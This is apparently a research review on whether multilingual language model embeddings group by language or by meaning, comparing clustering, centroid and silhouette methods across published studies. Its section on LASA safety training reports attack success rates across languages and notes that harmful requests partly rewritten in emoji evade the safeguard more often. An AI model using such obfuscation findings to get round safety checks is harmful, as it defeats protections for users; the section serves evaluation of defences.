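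Suppose two directions account for 98% of the variance in the embeddings, and language appears only in the rest. The larger of the two must account for at least 49%. If the embeddings form a Gaussian cloud, splitting it in half along that direction explains 64% of the direction's variance, or at least 31% of the total. Splitting by language could explain at most 2%. K-means would therefore return mixed-language clusters, even though a probe could identify the language of almost every sentence. The clusters wouldn't necessarily be semantic either, since topics may also lie in the smaller directions.

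The failure on XGLM probably doesn't carry over to k-means, because it arises from estimating the shape of each cloud of embeddings in thousands of dimensions, and k-means estimates only centroids. K-means has its own difficulties in high dimensions, but they don't bias every sentence towards its own language.

The component counts also come from single tokens. Pooling could weaken the dominance of a few directions, or strengthen it if the first token's spike varies with sentence length. The sentence-level version of ILO correlated with transfer at 0.93, so a measure can still be useful after pooling. But subtracting the overall mean changed the peak value of sentence-level ILO by up to 0.127, compared with at most 0.010 for the token-level version. K-means on vectors scaled to length one could be similarly sensitive to subtracting the mean.

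*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders. When a few directions held most of the variance, measures based on ranks or absolute differences did better than cosine similarity, by about 20% on average. K-means is likely to be affected at least as much as cosine similarity, because it squares differences and so gives large ones extra weight.

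Anyone running the k-means test should therefore report how many components hold 98% of the variance. If the number is very small, removing the top few components and clustering again is a useful check. A better match with topic would suggest that those components were obscuring the topics, and a worse match would suggest that they contained topic information.

### Does centring remove what the test is looking for?

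Centring by language removes the clearest sign that a model separates languages, which is what the test is supposed to check. It also requires language labels, which k-means is meant to do without. Libovický and colleagues call centring an "oracle experiment" for this reason.

The objection is right that a low language score after exact centring is no evidence that the model is language-neutral, because the language partition then explains none of the variation. Only the raw embeddings can show whether language is the largest source of variation, so a study that reports only centred results leaves that question unanswered.

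But we may also want to know whether the model represents meaning in the same way across languages once the offset is removed. We can't always tell from raw embeddings, because a large offset can hide topics that the languages share, as in the eight-sentence example. Centring removes the offset, but it doesn't guarantee that sentences will cluster by topic. Suppose the English football and cooking sentences lie at $(2, 0)$ and $(-2, 0)$, and the Spanish ones at $(0, 2)$ and $(0, -2)$. Each language's centroid is already at the origin, so centring changes nothing. With two clusters, pairing English football with Spanish football gives $\varphi = 8$, and so does pairing English football with Spanish cooking. K-means is therefore as likely to return the wrong pairing as the right one.

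Centring is only safe if the languages have the same mix of content. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) points out that a language's mean vector also contains the average content of the corpus. In a parallel corpus, this part is the same for every language, so subtracting it doesn't affect how the languages compare. In other collections, subtracting it can distort the comparison. For example, suppose football sentences lie at 2 and cooking sentences at −2 on a topic axis, and 90% of the English sentences but only 10% of the Spanish ones are about football. The English mean is then 1.6 and the Spanish mean −1.6. After centring, English football is at 0.4, Spanish football at 3.6 and Spanish cooking at −0.4, so English football is much closer to Spanish cooking than to Spanish football.

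The best solution is to report both runs, with the same sentences, scaling and range of $k$. For the centred run, the scores that matter are the match with topic and how often translations share a cluster, each compared with shuffled labels. If the corpus is large enough, the centroids should come from separate sentences, with all translations of a sentence kept on the same side of the split. The two runs can then be read together:

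| Raw embeddings | Centred embeddings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters follow language | Mixed-language clusters follow topic | The languages share topics but have a large offset |
| Clusters follow language | Clusters follow topic only within each language, or not at all | An offset isn't the only difference, and there is little sign of shared topics |
| Mixed-language clusters follow topic | Mixed-language clusters follow topic | The languages share topics and the offset is small |
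| Clusters follow neither | Clusters follow neither | Something else dominates, such as sentence length or an outlier dimension |

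## What clustering has found in multilingual models

Some early evidence on whether models group sentences by meaning or by language came from plots of translation systems' vectors. If a system's encoder produced nearly the same vectors for a sentence and its translations, those vectors would work as an interlingua, a common code for all the languages.

### Plots of early translation systems

*Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) looked for an interlingua in a network trained to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean. The researchers took 74 phrases that existed in all three languages, translated each version into the other two, and plotted the resulting 9,978 vectors with t-SNE. They saw "strong visual evidence of a shared representation". However, the vectors were not sentence embeddings, because each represented a single step in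 writing a translation.

*A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (2018) plotted mean-pooled embeddings of four sentences from United Nations documents, each in English, French and Russian. After PCA reduced the vectors from 512 dimensions to two, the points formed four separate groups, one for each sentence. However, the plot had only twelve points, and if the four sentences were about different things, an encoder that captured only their rough subject could have produced the same groups.

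In *From bilingual to multilingual Neural-based Machine Translation by Incremental Training*, Escolano, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2019) found that sentence vectors grouped by language rather than by meaning. They gave each language its own encoder and decoder, with no shared parameters. They trained the English and Turkish parts together, with a penalty whenever the vectors for a sentence and its translation were poorly correlated. They then added a Kazakh encoder by training it with the existing English decoder. When they used UMAP to plot the vectors for 381 sentences that existed in all three languages, each language formed its own group.

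Their explanation is that correlation doesn't fix the scale of the vectors, so each language can occupy its own region. The penalty also subtracts each language's mean before comparing the vectors, so training didn't constrain the language offset. Adding the same vector to every Turkish sentence, for example, wouldn't change the penalty. Escolano and colleagues had tried stricter penalties, but these confined all the sentences to so small a region that the decoder could no longer tell them apart.

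The separate groups didn't prevent translation. The system scored 14.82 from Turkish to English on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, while an ordinary system scored 14.31. The Kazakh encoder also worked with the Turkish decoder, although the two had never been trained together. That pair scored 4.36, and ordinary systems that translated through English scored 4.74. These are poor translations, but the small difference suggests that the languages shared more structure than the plot showed. Escolano and colleagues also mention similar groups by language in a system with one shared encoder, so separate encoders may not fully explain the grouping.

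A plot like this is weaker evidence than a clustering. UMAP is designed to keep near neighbours together, usually about 15 for each point. A sentence in this corpus has only two translations, so most of its neighbours must be different sentences. If those are in its own language, the plot can show three islands even when every sentence's nearest neighbour is one of its translations. The gaps between islands aren't to scale either. We can only judge a plot by eye, whereas k-means uses the full vectors, and we can score the result against language and content, compare it with shuffled labels, and repeat it with another $k$.

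### Clusters of words in three multilingual models

Mousi, Durrani and colleagues (2024) ran the closest large study, *Exploring Alignment in Shared Cross-lingual Spaces*, but they clustered the vectors of individual words in context instead of sentences, using k-means with $K=600$. They used the base versions of mT5, mBERT and XLM-R, which are now several generations old, and text in English, German, French, Spanish and Arabic. For each model they clustered the initial embeddings and five layers, both before and after fine-tuning on a task such as translation or recognising names. They call each cluster a concept and use two measures of what the languages share.

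**Concept alignment** starts from separate clusterings of each language. A German cluster counts as aligned if at least 80% of its distinct words have a translation in one particular English cluster:

$$\frac{\text{words in } C_{\text{German}} \text{ with a translation in } C_{\text{English}}}{\text{all words in } C_{\text{German}}} \geq 0.8$$

The translations come from a dictionary that was estimated automatically from parallel text and lists the ten most likely translations of each word. The score is the percentage of clusters in one language that align with a cluster in the other. Mousi and colleagues consider only clusters with more than five distinct words and don't match clusters whose sizes differ by more than 40%.

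**Concept overlap** is the percentage of overlapping clusters when text in both languages is clustered together. A cluster counts as overlapping if each language supplies at least 30% of its text.

| Measure | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | mBERT fine-tuned to recognise names, German and English | Up to 42% |
| Alignment | mT5 encoder before fine-tuning, German and English | Up to 20% |
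| Alignment | mT5 decoder before fine-tuning, German and English | Under 3% |
| Overlap | Most settings | Peaks near 50% |
| Overlap | mT5 decoder before fine-tuning, French and English | Peaks near 80% |
| Overlap | mT5 decoder before fine-tuning, Arabic and English | Peaks near 25% |
| Overlap | mT5 decoder after translation training | Under 20%, and under 5% in the last layers |

Alignment generally rose with depth but dipped at the last layer. In the lower layers, many clusters grouped words by form, such as English words ending in "-ly" or German words ending in "-lich". Higher layers had more clusters based on meaning, including one of German colour words and a matching English one.

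After Mousi and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 to translate between French and English, its French, German and Spanish clusters all aligned better with its English ones, even though the fine-tuning included no German or Spanish. The fine-tuned model scored between 18.9 and 28.2 BLEU on four German-to-English test sets, whereas the original model scored at most 0.20.

#### What the two measures capture

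A high alignment score means that two languages are organised in similar ways, but it doesn't show whether they occupy the same region. Adding the same vector to every German word vector, or rotating all of them together, would change neither the German clusters nor the alignment score. Two models trained separately on one language each could therefore score well, particularly since Zhou and colleagues found that a rotation can map one such model onto another.

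Overlap more directly measures whether clusters mix languages, but the words in an overlapping cluster don't have to share a meaning. One overlapping cluster in a lower layer of mT5 consisted of German and English words containing "olog". Such a cluster could include both "apology" and "Biologie".

This makes the difference between French and Arabic harder to interpret. Mousi and colleagues attribute it to how closely the languages are related to English, including their vocabulary and script. But French and English also share many strings of letters, which can put words in the same cluster whether or not they mean the same thing. The sample clusters in the paper's appendix fit this explanation. Of the 33 overlapping clusters that combine English with German, French or Spanish, ten have labels such as "words ending with 'able'". None of the nine Arabic–English clusters does. These proportions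 mean little because the researchers chose the clusters as illustrations. But Arabic and English words can't share letters, so the 25% for Arabic may be better evidence of shared meaning than the 80% for French.

The low overlap at the end of the translation decoder is less surprising. By then the model has to produce a word in a particular language, so "house" and "Haus" need different vectors. Clusters there can still align across languages, because aligned clusters don't have to be in the same place. In mBERT trained to recognise names, overlap stayed high in the last layers. Mousi and colleagues suggest this is because the task puts place names from all languages in one category, whether or not they are translations of each other.

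#### How much depends on the settings

A cluster can be substantially mixed and still miss the 30% threshold. If every cluster were 75% English and 25% German, the overlap score would be zero. If language had no effect on the clusters and each language supplied half the words, about 96% of clusters with 20 members would pass, and nearly all larger ones. A peak near 50% therefore means that language still affects many clusters.

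An unaligned cluster isn't necessarily language-specific either. Suppose k-means puts ten German colour words in one cluster but splits their English translations equally between two. Each English cluster then contains translations of only half the German words, so the German cluster fails the 80% test. It would also fail if the dictionary lacked enough of the translations. The 42% is therefore not evidence that the other 58% of concepts exist in only one language.

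Mousi and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may seem arbitrary, but they found the same overall patterns when they varied the alignment threshold from 70% to 90% and the number of translations per word from 5 to 20. They report that the patterns also hold for values of $K$ between 600 and 1,400, based on earlier work and their own initial experiments. These results support comparisons between layers or languages more than they support any particular percentage, because stricter thresholds must lower the scores and smaller clusters can change which words have to match.

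They also filtered words by frequency, with a threshold of ten occurrences, which presumably removed rarer words. Many names and technical terms are rare, so the results mostly describe common vocabulary. The dictionary is probably also most reliable for common words, since it was estimated from parallel text.

The paper acknowledges that clustering shows which concepts a model encodes, but not whether the model uses them to make predictions, and that the link between alignment and translation quality is only a correlation. Memory and time limited how much text the researchers could cluster, so they may have missed many concepts. Extracting the vectors took 500 GB of memory, and some other clustering algorithms needed too much computation to try.

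Sentence embeddings could separate by language even in a model where many word clusters mix languages. If every German word vector contains the same small shift, mean pooling preserves that shift in full, while differences between the words partly cancel out.

### Clusters of sentences and passages

There is little direct evidence on sentences. The studies below either score clusters against only language or only content, or don't cluster individual texts at all. Kiepura and colleagues came closest to testing both, using Swiss legal passages. They compared k-means clusters with the passages' languages and also tested how well the embeddings matched passages with the same content.

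For the content test, they checked whether a passage's translation was among its ten nearest neighbours in a collection of passages in all the languages. They then used a linear transformation to remove information about each passage's cluster, and searched again. They fitted the clusters and the transformation on half the passages and ran the search for the other half.

Four of their ten encoders are multilingual. In the table, "match" is the adjusted Rand index between clusters and languages, and "change" is how much the share of translations found rose or fell after the removal.

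| Encoder | German–French court summaries: match | Change | Three-language law articles: match | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5-small | 1.00 | +0.645 | 1.00 | +0.201 |
| E5-base | 1.00 | +0.381 | 0.57 | +0.041 |
| E5-large | 1.00 | +0.100 | 0.55 | +0.017 |
| Nomic-v2 | 0.98 | +0.079 | 0.00 | −0.004 |

With E5-small, the search at first found only about 32% of the German–French translations, because passages in the same language filled the top ten places. After the removal, it found about 96%. The embeddings therefore contained enough shared content to match nearly all the translations, even though k-means had split the passages perfectly by language. This resembles the first version of the eight sentences, where a large language offset hid topics the languages shared.

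With all three sizes of E5, the clusters match the languages perfectly on the court summaries, but removing the clusters helped E5-small more than six times as much as E5-large. E5-large had probably found most of the translations already. The matching score is at its maximum once two clusters coincide with two languages, so it doesn't show how much language dominates the distances.

The other six encoders were built mainly for English, yet they also split German from French almost perfectly, so a split this clean doesn't require a multilingual model. They may have separated the languages by spelling and common word endings, without representing much of the content in either.

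K-means can miss language information in a model's embeddings, as it did with Nomic-v2. On the law articles, the model's clusters were unrelated to language, and the two largest principal components captured only about 1% of the directions that distinguish the languages. But when Kiepura and colleagues used another method, which removes many more directions, a classifier became worse at identifying the language, so the embeddings must have contained that information.

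The same encoders gave similar results on 856 news articles in English, German, Spanish and Chinese. The match between clusters and language was 0.76 to 0.78 for the three E5 models and 0.01 for Nomic-v2. The articles come in pairs that report independently on the same event, so differences in what journalists chose to cover may have contributed to the clusters.

Finding a translation is also a different task from forming topic clusters, since nearest neighbours can end up in separate clusters. A better test would score k-means clusters by topic before and after removing the language information. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran nearly this test, but removed information about each text's source rather than its language. They grouped English-language bill summaries and newspaper articles into 21 clusters and compared these with 21 policy topics. Removing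 the source information improved the match with topic for all ten encoders, and for one of them the adjusted Rand index rose from 0.171 to 0.328. For texts in different languages, they measured only retrieval, though they also found that the first principal component of E5 embeddings separated German from French court summaries almost exactly.

#### Studies that score only content

*Trilingual Topic Modeling of Sri Lankan Parliamentary Debates* includes a small k-means test alongside its main method. The researchers reduced the embeddings of 288 speeches to five dimensions with UMAP, grouped them into 13 clusters and compared these with 13 topics, which gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.184. The labelled sample is a poor test of whether the clusters mix languages, because a model that kept the three languages completely apart would have scored almost as well as one that mixed them. Before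 the researchers dropped the rarest topics, the sample contained 273 speeches in Sinhala, 19 in Tamil and 8 in English.

*Claim2Vec* (Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) had a much better mix of languages but used hierarchical clustering instead of k-means. On 1,187 fact-checked claims in 22 languages, clusters of BGE-M3 embeddings matched groups of claims about the same fact with an adjusted Rand index of 0.845, which is strong evidence of grouping by content. But an encoder built mainly for English still reached 0.409, so a fair part of such a score may come from matching claims within a language or from names spelled alike across languages.

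Language can still interfere with clustering in a larger collection. BGE-M3 split claims about one incident into three clusters, partly because some mentioned a "heart attack" and others "heart poison", and partly because some were in Serbo-Croatian and others in Spanish or English. A score for content counts both errors in the same way, so finding out how often language was responsible would require checking the languages on each side of every wrong split.

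*Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings* (2025) ran a fast version of k-means on news articles in several languages and scored the clusters by whether their articles belonged together. Chang and colleagues scored their topic models only by how well each cluster's top words matched across languages.

#### Spectral clustering of Bible translations

*Assessing the Similarity of Cross-Lingual Seq2Seq Sentence Embeddings Using Low-Resource Spectral Clustering* (Moll and Rabbani, 2025) uses the mathematics of spectral clustering to measure how hard it is to align the embeddings of one language with those of another. Spectral clustering builds a graph that links similar points and uses the graph's eigenvectors to find groups. The paper's title suggests a test closely related to the k-means test, but its purpose is different.

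The study embedded about 403 verses of the Book of Revelation in each language, using mean pooling in M2M100, a translation model that covers 100 languages. For each pair of languages, it built a joint graph and summed the squares of the graph's 400 smallest eigenvalues. A low total means the two sets of embeddings have a similar structure. The method doesn't require information about which verses correspond, which is useful because Bible translations can order or divide verses differently.

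The totals partly follow language families. Spanish was closer to Italian (a total of 101) than to French (296). But Bengali was closer to Kannada (98), which belongs to a different family, than to its relative Gujarati (231). In a second experiment, which used the NLLB translation model and 997 parallel sentences from FLORES+, Kazakh was closer to Mongolian (226) than to its relatives Tatar (413) and Kyrgyz (461).

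Moll and Rabbani don't assign individual verses to clusters, so their results can't show whether a verse would cluster with its translation or with other verses in its own language. The same limitation applies to studies that use one vector per language, such as *CREST* and *Deep Language Geometry* (2025), which runs k-means on 106 vectors derived from the weights of language models. Both can show which languages a model treats as similar, but they have no vectors for individual sentences that could be grouped by meaning.

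## Why studies disagree about the middle layers

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about what organises a model's middle layers. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues conclude that meaning organises the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and six other models, while language organises the layers at both ends. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn conclude that language is a major organising factor in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. At layers 1, 8 and 16, at least 98% of the sentences in each language were nearest to their own language's centroid.

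Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues scored two known groupings, while Martins and Dunn measured distances to known centroids, and neither study ran k-means.

### Silhouette scores

Yang and colleagues took a set of queries in several languages and recorded a vector for each version at every layer. They grouped the vectors once by language and once by query, so that each query group contained one query in all its languages. They then computed a silhouette score for each grouping.

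For a vector $x$, let $d_{\text{in}}$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group. For every other group, take the average distance from $x$ to its members, and let $d_{\text{out}}$ be the smallest of these averages. The silhouette value of $x$ is

$$\text{sil}(x)=\frac{d_{\text{out}}-d_{\text{in}}}{\max(d_{\text{in}},\,d_{\text{out}})}$$

A vector's silhouette score ranges from −1 to 1. A score near 1 means that the vector's group is tight and far from the others, 0 means that another group is just as close, and a negative score means that another group is closer. The score for a grouping is the average over all its vectors.

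For example, suppose the eight sentences lie at $(\pm a, \pm t, \pm s)$ with $a=1$, $t=5$ and $s=1$, so topic separates the sentences far more than language does. The English question about football is at $(1, 5, 1)$. The other three English sentences are 2, 10 and 10.2 units away, so $d_{\text{in}}$ is 7.4. The four Spanish sentences are 2, 2.8, 10.2 and 10.4 units away, so $d_{\text{out}}$ is 6.4. The silhouette value is $(6.4-7.4)/7.4=-0.14$. Every other sentence has the same value by symmetry, so the language grouping scores −0.14. The topic grouping scores 0.78, and the query grouping, which pairs each sentence with its translation, scores 0.17.

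In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the query score rose towards the middle layers and then fell, while the language score did the opposite. Yang and colleagues use the term "semantic bottleneck" for the layer where the query score exceeds the language score by the most. This was layer 14 of 32 in Llama, and between 45% and 68% of the way through the network in six Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The bottleneck came earlier in larger Qwen2.5 models but later in larger Qwen3 models, so there is no clear trend with size. The pattern in Llama was nearly the same when Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's translations with those from Google Translate or NLLB.

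*Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) reports a similar pattern using a simpler measure. Shao and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct logic and maths problems in five languages and compared the last token's hidden state at each layer. Versions of the same problem in different languages were most similar in the middle layers and grew less similar towards the end. Different problems in the same language showed the opposite pattern. Similarity in the earliest layers varied, which they attribute to differences in how languages split into tokens.

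### Why the two scores are hard to compare

A silhouette score is a questionable way to compare grouping by language with grouping by query. Rautenstrauch and Ohler (2025), in *Shortcomings of silhouette in single-cell integration benchmarking*, explain that researchers developed it to judge clusters found by an algorithm, for instance to choose how many clusters to make from one set of vectors. Yang and colleagues instead used it to score groups defined by labels and to compare layers, each of which has its own set of vectors.

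Rautenstrauch and Ohler examined the same two changes in biology, where researchers combine cells from several laboratories and want them to group by cell type instead of by laboratory. Very different arrangements of cells could get identical scores, and in some datasets the score was better when the cells were still clearly separated by laboratory.

Grouping by language also produces far fewer and larger groups than grouping by query. With 300 queries in ten languages, there are ten language groups of 300 vectors each, but 300 query groups of ten. $d_{\text{out}}$ depends on the nearest other group, which is one of 299 for a query but one of only nine for a language. Adding queries that resemble existing ones therefore tends to lower the query score, even though the model hasn't changed. In the eight-sentence example, removing the statements leaves one sentence per topic in each language,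 and the query score rises from 0.17 to 0.80.

Small samples affect the language score too. Each sentence has a translation that reduces its distance from the other language, but it has no equally close partner in its own language. This is why the language score in the example is below zero. With hundreds of queries, the effect would be negligible.

A higher query score also doesn't guarantee that k-means would group sentences by meaning. In the earlier example of 1,000 English sentences and their uniformly shifted Spanish translations, the query score is 0.36 and the language score is 0.18, so meaning dominates by Yang and colleagues' criterion. Yet with two clusters, a split by language has lower k-means error than any split that keeps translations together.

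Rautenstrauch and Ohler also describe a "nearest-cluster issue". A group can score near zero because it overlaps with just one other group, even if it is far from all the rest. For example, if Spanish overlaps with Portuguese but is far from Swahili, the score would not reflect the distance from Swahili. They address this by measuring the average distance to the members of all other groups.

The rise and fall of each score is better evidence than the gap between them, because the number and size of the groups stay the same from layer to layer. Subtracting the average score each grouping gets with shuffled labels would also help. The bottleneck is defined as the layer with the largest gap, so every model would have one, even a model whose language score was higher throughout. Yang and colleagues also have evidence from t-SNE maps, which show translations grouped together in the middle layers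 and sentences grouped by language at both ends.

### What distance to a centroid measures

Martins and Dunn mean-pooled the hidden states of 400,000 Europarl sentences, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. They standardised the embeddings at each layer, averaged each language's embeddings to get its centroid, and measured the cosine distance from each sentence to the three centroids.

The share of sentences nearest their own centroid was lowest at layer 2, where it was 96.5% for Spanish, and was above 99% for all three languages from layer 9 to layer 15. On TED talks, the lowest share was 92.1%, for French at layer 3. So this measure shows little sign of a special middle region, although the paper's plots show more overlap between the languages at layer 8 than at layer 16.

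In places, they say these results show that sentences are closer to other sentences in their language than to their own translations. But distances to centroids don't show this. In the example with $a=1$, $t=5$ and $s=1$, the language centroids are at $(1,0,0)$ and $(-1,0,0)$. The English question about football is 5.1 units from the English centroid and 5.5 from the Spanish one. The same is true of every other sentence, so 100% are nearest their own language's centroid. Yet the question is 2 units from its translation and an average of 7.4 units from the other English sentences.

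K-means with two clusters would split these vectors by topic, because that leaves a total squared distance of 16, compared with 208 for a split by language. The centroid result can therefore hold even if meaning matters far more than language.

This happens because the distance from an embedding $x$ to the centroid $c_j$ of language $j$ is

$$\lVert x-c_j\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2-2\,x\cdot c_j+\lVert c_j\rVert^2$$

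The term $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is the same for every language, so it can't affect which centroid is nearest. Only the part of $x$ that lies along the centroids matters. Making every difference in content at right angles to the centroids a hundred times larger would not change which sentences are nearest their own centroid. The same is true of cosine distance, because it divides by the same length of $x$ for every language.

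K-means can split embeddings by language even when language accounts for very little of their variation. Suppose two languages form round clouds of equal size in 2,048 dimensions. For 99% of sentences to be nearest their own language's centroid, the centroids must be about 4.7 single-dimension standard deviations apart. Language then accounts for only about 0.3% of the total variation. Real embeddings are less evenly spread, so the true share is probably larger, but it can't be calculated from the 99% figure alone. K-means could still split such embeddings by language if no single difference in content were as large as the difference between languages.

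Martins and Dunn also report average distances to the centroids. At layer 8, for example, the average distance from Portuguese sentences to the Portuguese centroid was 1.16 standard deviations below the mean of all distances at that layer. But measuring the distances in standard deviations removes their original scale, so these figures don't show how far apart the languages are relative to differences in content either.

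The authors acknowledge that they haven't ruled out shared conceptual information in the middle layers. Their data support the claim that language remains recoverable there. But they also write that "language remains the major factor organizing the embedding space", and supporting that claim would require comparing the variation due to language with the variation due to content.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the middle layers represent language itself, not just spelling. They collected 70 strings that are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, and placed each after a sentence in Portuguese, Spanish or French. They averaged only the tokens of the original string, so the words were identical in every condition. The preceding sentence still changed the string's embedding. The effect was largest for French, and much smaller in the first and last layers than in between.

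The same experiment shows that the centroids reflect more than language. At layer 15, every string was nearest the French centroid, even those in a clearly Portuguese or Spanish context. The centroids came from parliamentary proceedings and the strings from news sources, so differences in length or register may have moved the strings closer to the French centroid.

### Language and meaning at the same layer

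*CLaS-Bench* (2026) examines language in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models Yang and colleagues studied. Linear probes identified the language with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward, and layer 14 is the semantic bottleneck. Translations can therefore be close together at a layer where a linear probe can still identify the language of each.

Holmström and colleagues also found wide bands of layers where they could read language only from the lower-variance directions. The band ran from layer 7 to layer 19 in BLOOM-7.1B and was 19 to 23 layers wide in the Qwen3 models. In SmolLM3-3B it ran from layer 1 to layer 28, so it isn't always confined to the middle.

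Martins and Dunn suggest distinguishing layers by how strongly they express language, not by whether they contain it. This seems right, and silhouette scores come closer than probes to measuring that strength.

The evidence on early layers is less clear. Yang and colleagues found that language dominates there. Martins and Dunn's classifier for about 200 languages did best at layer 1, but its score only fell from 0.91 to a minimum of 0.88. *CLaS-Bench* describes early layers as language-agnostic, partly because the average vectors of different languages point in more similar directions there. That similarity is weaker evidence, because anisotropy alone can produce it.

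Studies also differ in which layer they count as early. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, the accuracy of language classifiers rose by about 76 percentage points between layer 0 (the initial embeddings) and layer 1. A study that uses layer 0 as its early layer could therefore reach a very different conclusion from one that uses layer 1.

### Only some languages overlap

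The answer also depends on which languages a study includes. *High-Dimensional Interlingual Representations of Large Language Models* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya et al., 2025) compared parallel FLORES-200 sentences in 31 languages, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from four families. In t-SNE maps of Aya Expanse 8B, the languages were mostly separate at layers 0 and 32, but at layer 16, English and Russian overlapped with Indonesian, and Chinese overlapped with French.

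Most of the overlapping languages were high-resource, meaning that they have a lot of text available. Some low-resource languages also overlapped with other languages, often from the same region, while the rest stayed separate. The authors repeated the maps with four t-SNE settings and found only small changes in which languages overlapped.

They also used average neuron correlation, one of the four measures that Holmström and colleagues later compared. Correlations were higher between high-resource languages and between languages from the same family or region. In the middle layers of Gemma-2 9B, the average correlation between languages was above 0.5. In Aya Expanse, only the averages for high-resource pairs and for pairs from the same region were that high.

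A language offset doesn't affect these correlations, so the lower values for low-resource languages suggest that these languages differ from the others by more than an offset. Centring by language therefore probably wouldn't make them fully overlap with the others.

It is hard to tell whether the pattern comes from the amount of training text or from how closely the languages are related. Of the 18 high-resource languages in the study, 14 are Indo-European, compared with four of the 13 low-resource ones. Wilie and colleagues acknowledge that this imbalance may explain part of the pattern.

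An average over all languages can hide these differences. A test on English, French and Chinese might show a largely shared middle region, while a test with more low-resource languages might show several separate ones. It is therefore better to report a score for each language, along with the other languages its nearest neighbours belong to.

### A fair comparison

Yang and colleagues' study differs from Martins and Dunn's in almost every other respect too:

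| | Yang and colleagues | Martins and Dunn |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, with 7 to 32 billion parameters | One, with 1 billion parameters |
| Languages | Includes distant ones, such as English, Swahili and Bengali | Portuguese, Spanish and French |
| Text | Queries, including harmful requests | Parliamentary proceedings and TED talks |
| Pooling | Not stated | Mean |
| Standardising | None described | At each layer |
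| Measure | Silhouette scores for two groupings | Cosine distance to language centroids |

Model size could be a real cause of the disagreement. In Holmström and colleagues' comparison, Wilie and colleagues' neighbourhood measure, ILO, was 0.25 for the smallest BLOOM model (560 million parameters) and 0.40 for the largest. Llama 3.2 1B may therefore separate languages more than an 8-billion-parameter model does.

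**The choice of languages** is a less likely explanation. Martins and Dunn used three Romance languages, which we would expect to overlap more than English, Swahili and Bengali do, so their choice should have made them less likely to find the languages separated.

The content of Yang and colleagues' data probably favours clustering by meaning, because the requests cover very different topics, such as building a bomb and running a brothel, whereas parliamentary sentences share much of their vocabulary and style. Each sentence in a corpus of 400,000 also has many similar ones, so the corpus's query score would probably be low at every layer.

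**Pooling** could matter most in the last layers. A model uses the last token's hidden state to predict the first word of its answer, which has to be in a particular language. Last-token embeddings may therefore separate languages more sharply there than mean-pooled ones. *LinguaMap* (2026) favors mean pooling for comparing languages because averaging over all the tokens captures the meaning of the whole sentence, even when two languages split it into very different tokens.

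**Standardising** could matter too, because without it silhouette scores might mostly reflect a few dimensions with very large values.

The easiest useful test would change only the measure. A researcher could take one set of embeddings from every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and calculate silhouette scores, distances to centroids, the shares of variation due to language and meaning, and k-means clusters for several values of $k$. If nearly all sentences were nearest their own language's centroid at layer 14, but the clusters there followed topic, the studies wouldn't conflict. The researcher could then repeat the test on Llama 3.2 1B with the same sentences, languages, pooling and scaling to see whether model size changes the result.

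### Safety training at the chosen layer

Yang and colleagues also used their chosen layer to improve safety training. They trained a small classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, using only the hidden states at the semantic bottleneck. They then trained the model to answer with the classifier's verdict available. When the classifier detects a harmful request, the software adds a written instruction to refuse in the user's language.

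The safety training used English, Chinese and Korean, and the tests used those three languages and seven others. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, fell from 24.7% to 2.8%. For comparison, the authors trained the same models with KTO, a standard method that learns from answers labelled desirable or undesirable. The figures below are percentages, averaged over two sets of harmful requests:

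| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, all languages | Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | Qwen2.5-7B, all languages | Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 24.7 | 52 | 18.8 | 71 |
| KTO | 4.4 | 22 | 10.7 | 65 |
| LASA | 2.8 | 12 | 4.1 | 19 |

KTO alone achieved most of the average improvement on Llama. The best evidence for using the middle layer comes from Swahili on Qwen2.5-7B, where KTO reduced the rate by only 6 points and LASA by 52. Swahili wasn't in the safety training data, so what the classifier learned from other languages must have carried over.

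Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers at four other layers of Llama, two near the input and two near the output, and safety got worse towards both ends. With the final layer, the average attack success rate was 8.0%, higher than with KTO alone. This gives some support to the geometric claim, because the layer identified using silhouette scores was also useful for a different purpose. But the comparison doesn't show that layer 14 is better than, say, layer 12 or 18.

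The result also doesn't show that the classifier worked because meaning dominates the distances at layer 14. A classifier can learn to ignore language, so it needs only a sign of harm that is similar across languages. The middle layers might also be better for detecting harm in any single language. Comparing the classifier's accuracy on English and Swahili at every layer would help test this. If English accuracy stayed high at the final layer while Swahili accuracy fell, separation between languages would be a likely cause of the fall.

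The figures for Swahili are also less certain than the others. GPT-4o judged whether the answers were safe, and in a manual check of 200 answers it was right 96.5% of the time overall but only 80% in Swahili. Some of the Swahili answers printed in the paper are also barely coherent. One is translated there as "Sorry, I don't know what to ask for before." Such an answer counts as safe, but it isn't good evidence that the model understood the request and refused it.

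LASA was also less effective against some harmful requests written partly in emoji. Attacks succeeded 3% of the time when the emoji closely matched the words they replaced, but 11% of the time when the reader had to infer the meaning. For the requests that required inference, the rate was 4% with ORPO, another standard training method. The classifier seems to depend on the harmful meaning already being explicit at the layer it reads. Because the model receives the classifier's verdict as a written note, we can't tell from these results whether the model itself relies on the shared region when it answers.

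## Whether cross-lingual training produced the shared clusters

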